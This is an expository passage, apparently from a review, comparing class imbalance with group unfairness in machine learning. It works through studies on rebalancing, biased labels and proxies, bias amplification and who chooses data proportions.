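The same difference appears when a class or group is entirely absent from the training data. A classifier cannot predict an absent class, but it can still classify members of an absent group correctly if the same features matter for them as for other groups.

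Ma and colleagues work out when a group's size affects the predictions of a model that does not use group membership, even with unlimited data. If group B's share of the data grows, the predicted odds of being positive rise for feature values at which members of B are more likely to be positive than members of A, fall where they are less likely, and stay the same where the two groups are equally likely. In the earlier SAT example, minority applicants with a score of 1250 succeed and majority applicants with that score do not, so adding minority applicants would raise the predicted chance of success at 1250.

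They then divide the change from the original data to equal cells into three steps. On Adult, for a model without the sex column, these would be:

1. Adding high-earning women until women's base rate equals men's. This multiplies the odds of being a high earner by up to 3.56, with the largest increase for features found only in high-earning women.
2. Making the numbers of men and women equal. This changes the odds only where men and women with the same features have different chances of being high earners.
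3. Making the classes equal. This multiplies everyone's odds by 2.29.

The effects of the three steps add up when expressed as log-odds. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each step contributes to a lower bound on how much the gap in true positive rates shrinks. This is probably the best formal support for treating class imbalance and group unfairness as the same problem, because it measures all three imbalances on one scale. But the proof assumes that the disadvantaged group is smaller, has the lower base rate and is over-represented among the positives who just miss the threshold, so it cannot show that unfairness always arises this way.

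In their simulations, the two imbalances also had different effects. They trained logistic regressions on 6,000 examples with equal base rates and reduced group B from 3,000 people to 60. The gap in true positive rates between the groups generally grew, while accuracy stayed fairly stable on a test set with equal numbers in each combination of group and class. When they kept the groups equal in size and made positives rarer in group B, accuracy fell. The gap grew at first but then shrank, because the model was missing positives in both groups.

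### Rebalancing the features or the final classifier

Yang and colleagues' own experiments provide evidence that the types of shift need different remedies. They trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, and for one comparison they split each network into the part that learns features and the final classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. They trained each part with and without balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training:

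| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under class imbalance, the networks seem to have learned useful features, and only the final step favoured the common class. Under attribute imbalance, where one group has too few examples, rebalancing the final step did nothing, and better features helped a little. Spurious correlation, where class and group are associated, behaved like class imbalance. The results therefore separate attribute imbalance from the other two problems, rather than separating classes from groups.

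This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues sorted each dataset by its most dominant shift, and half of the 12 datasets have more than one. The next table shows the four datasets that have exactly one of the first three types, along with CheXpert, which has two. It compares ordinary training with CRT, a method that retrains the final classifier on class-balanced samples:

| Dataset | Type of shift | Ordinary training | CRT | Change |
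|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.4% | +3.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | +1.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 65.4% | −1.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.1% | −0.5 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Class and attribute imbalance | 41.7% | 74.6% | +32.9 |

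The pattern is the same on the datasets with a single shift, but the differences are much smaller. The largest gain by far is on a dataset with two types of imbalance, so that one dataset could account for most of the average gain across a few datasets.

The zero for attribute imbalance is also questionable, because Yang and colleagues' default setting had no group labels, so "balanced" meant balanced by class. The three classes in MultiNLI are almost equal in size, and the two in MIMIC-CXR are split about 60 to 40. Balancing them changes little and does nothing about rare groups. However, they report that improvements under attribute imbalance stayed small even when the methods had group labels. They got consistent gains on image datasets by starting from networks pretrained on larger and more varied collections, which fits the idea that rare groups need better features.

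### Biased labels and proxies

Wrong labels can harm a group no matter how many examples of it are in the data. The study *Michael is better than Mehmet* points out that hiring tools often learn from employers' past decisions, including the unfair ones.

A similar problem arises when the label is a proxy, or substitute, for what the developer wants to predict. *Technical solutions to tackle AI bias*, an article by the software company Monadical, describes an algorithm whose training label was the money spent on a person's healthcare rather than the person's illnesses.

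As an invented example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 500 of them seriously ill. In group A, 450 of the ill patients have high medical costs, but in group B only 250 do, because treatment is harder to get. No healthy patient has high costs. A model that predicts high costs perfectly will find 90% of the ill patients in group A and 50% in group B. An audit based on the cost labels would show a true positive rate of 100% for both groups and no unfairness. The groups are already equal in size, and balancing the data across groups and labels would not change a model that predicts every label correctly.

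Dablain and colleagues assume correct labels, so their claim doesn't cover cases where the labels are wrong. Imbalanced data can have labelling errors too, since a bank's records may list undetected fraud as legitimate, and Dablain and colleagues could point to this as a parallel. But the parallel is between two kinds of labelling error, and rarity need not cause either of them.

Biased decisions don't always produce a biased model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses decision-makers who discriminate in choosing whose outcomes enter the data, and who know things about people that the data don't record. Suppose a lender interviews applicants from groups A and B who all have identical records. Half of each group do well in the interview, and 90% of those would repay, compared with 60% of the rest. The lender accepts everyone from group A but only those from group B who interview well. In the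 resulting data, 75% of A's borrowers repay and 90% of B's do.

A model trained on these data, without the interviews, would favour group B. The paper calls this bias reversal. In its basic model, the more biased the decision-maker, the more the resulting rule favours the disadvantaged group. In the lending example, group B gets the more favourable predictions even though it has only half as many records as group A. The reversal depends on labels that record what people did, such as repaying a loan, and does not occur if the label is the employer's own decision to hire.

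### When the disadvantaged group is common in the data

Some groups are at a disadvantage because they appear in the data too often. Monadical says that predictive algorithms have sent police to mainly Black neighbourhoods, though not necessarily because more crime happens there. Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police record 60% of the offences in the first and 20% in the second. The recorded base rates are then 6% and 2%. A model trained on these records would need only about a third as much evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, to flag someone from the first neighbourhood as to flag someone from the second.

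Dablain and colleagues' own data include a similar case. They label men in the COMPAS data "privileged", but men there have a higher recorded reoffending rate as well as being the larger group. At a 50% threshold, a model that uses sex labels a man a future reoffender at a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and a woman at 1.8, so being the larger group does not protect men from false alarms.

Someone who thinks the two problems are the same can answer that too many examples in one cell means too few in another, which the attribute term already covers. This defends the formula, but not the analogy between minority groups and minority classes. The formula also doesn't show whether two base rates differ because people behaved differently or because police looked harder in one place.

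### Balanced data can still produce biased models

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects in photographs from the COCO dataset and actions in photographs from imSitu. They then trained a second model, the attacker, to guess from the first network's output alone whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half the time.

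Some of this is unavoidable, because some objects and actions really do appear more often with one sex. The researchers therefore trained another attacker on the true labels, after adding enough random errors to match the network's performance. They call the difference between the two attackers' accuracies bias amplification, and measured it before and after discarding photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and women:

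| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex guessed correctly from the network's output | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Sex guessed correctly from labels with random errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing did not reduce the amplification in either collection. Wang and colleagues think the networks relied on things nobody had labelled. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network may link children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the network will predict cooking too often for women, even if the training set shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

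The paper's result is narrower than its title suggests. On COCO, balancing did make sex harder to guess from the network's output, by seven points. The comparison may also exaggerate the amplification, because one attacker had the network's detailed scores and the other had only yes-or-no labels. A network whose output reveals a person's sex does not necessarily make more errors for women than for men.

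Wang and colleagues had more success with an adversary, which penalises a network for learning features that reveal sex. On COCO, it reduced the amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points and lowered the F-score by only 1.2 points. Using the adversary on balanced data reduced the amplification further, to 2.51 points, but the F-score fell from 53.8 to 39.0, largely because balancing had discarded almost three-quarters of the training photographs.

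The data may still have been imbalanced in a feature nobody had recorded, but allowing for this makes it hard to test the claim that the two problems are the same, since one can always suspect another unrecorded imbalance. Ma and colleagues also show that a gap can remain even when the cells contain equal numbers of people and data are unlimited. The positives in one group may still have features that put more of them on the wrong side of the boundary.

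### Is bias only a data problem?

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its data. Hooker argues that resampling and reweighting work only if a developer knows in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and has complete labels for them and for every proxy. Large image and text datasets rarely meet these conditions.

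Hooker's main evidence concerns choices developers make for other reasons. She and her colleagues found that compressing a network disproportionately harmed predictions for people with rare attributes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a method for protecting privacy during training lowered accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Hooker adds that networks learn rare features late in training, so stopping early also affects some people more than others. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, where early stopping with the average loss greatly reduced accuracy on the worst cell.

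Hooker's argument sometimes supports the view that class imbalance and group unfairness are the same problem. In her examples, the design choice does harm because a group is rare, and she says that fairness often coincides with how a model treats under-represented features. She disagrees mainly with the idea that developers should always look to the data for a remedy. Compression can even help developers find problems without group labels. If they compare a network's predictions before and after compression, the examples whose predictions change are good candidates for a person to check.

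Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that the training method itself can add bias. When there is too little data, gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model, can overestimate the importance of weakly predictive features. The model's predictions then exaggerate the real disparity between the classes. Removing selected features reduced this bias without lowering accuracy.

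Philosophers have since taken up the dispute. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that people often talk past each other because they confuse where bias is located with who is responsible for it. It concludes that bias can enter through the data, the design of the algorithm or the building of the model. Hooker is also concerned with responsibility, because blaming the data excuses the people who design models.

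### Do classes have claims to fair treatment?

Dablain and colleagues give different reasons for caring about rare groups and rare classes. They connect fairness between groups with US discrimination law, such as the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* They say a rare class matters because it may carry more relevant information, as examples of malicious software do. A detector that misses malicious software harms the people whose computers are infected, not the class "malicious".

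This difference also means that levelling down has no equivalent for classes. Making a model less accurate for the better-served group can improve a measure of equality between groups. But if a model is right about 90% of one class and 60% of the other, lowering the first rate to 60% would only reduce its balanced accuracy, from 75% to 60%.

The two problems look more alike when the goal is to raise the lowest rate, because lowering the highest rate then doesn't help. Some classes also consist of people with moral claims. The positive class in a medical dataset may be patients with a rare disease, and a model that misses them harms them. So the moral difference doesn't always match the distinction between classes and groups.

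Some critics think fairness is a different kind of goal. *Bias in the Machine?* argues that developers cannot achieve it through statistical parity and bias mitigation alone. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* adds that methods for removing bias address only some kinds of bias and can draw attention away from other harms. If these critics are right, a shared formula can cover at most the unfairness that shows up in predictions, though that still matters to someone who is wrongly refused a loan.

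### Who decides what balanced data should look like?

A developer who rebalances data has to decide which proportions are right, because the dataset doesn't determine them. On Adult, for example, the methods described earlier produce different base rates for women, ranging up to 50%.

Yang and colleagues make a choice of this kind when they define classes as imbalanced if one is rare in training but the classes are equally common where people use the model. Fraud is usually rare in both places, and a bank with 1.1% fraud both in its records and among its future customers would have no class imbalance by this definition. The bank's problem is that ordinary training gives a missed fraud no more weight than a false alarm.

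For classes, the costs of errors can often determine the right proportions. If missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a bank with accurate probabilities should flag every transaction whose probability of fraud is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. For groups, the right proportions depend on what the developer owes each group and on whether a difference in base rates comes from people's real circumstances, past injustice or biased records.

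Yalcin and colleagues decided part of this question before searching for the best balance. They barred the search from making the classes or groups less balanced than in the original data, turning a majority into a minority, or increasing the privileged group's advantage. They justified the first rule by hypothesizing that greater imbalance would not help.

Protecting the worst-off subpopulation prepares a model for any mixture of subpopulations, so no one has to choose the proportions, but someone still has to choose the subpopulations. Ma and colleagues' method, ACASA, tries different amounts of synthetic data for each cell, with equal cells as only one option. It looks for the amounts that give the smallest gap in true positive rates without exceeding a set loss of accuracy. In their simulations, it produced a smaller gap than equal cells did, with a modest loss of accuracy. The developer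 still has to choose the fairness measure, the acceptable loss and the data on which to measure both.

*Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises Abeba Birhane's objection that the idea of fixing bias assumes a single correct answer. She argues that leaving the data as they are is also a choice that reflects values, and that data scientists should not make such choices alone.
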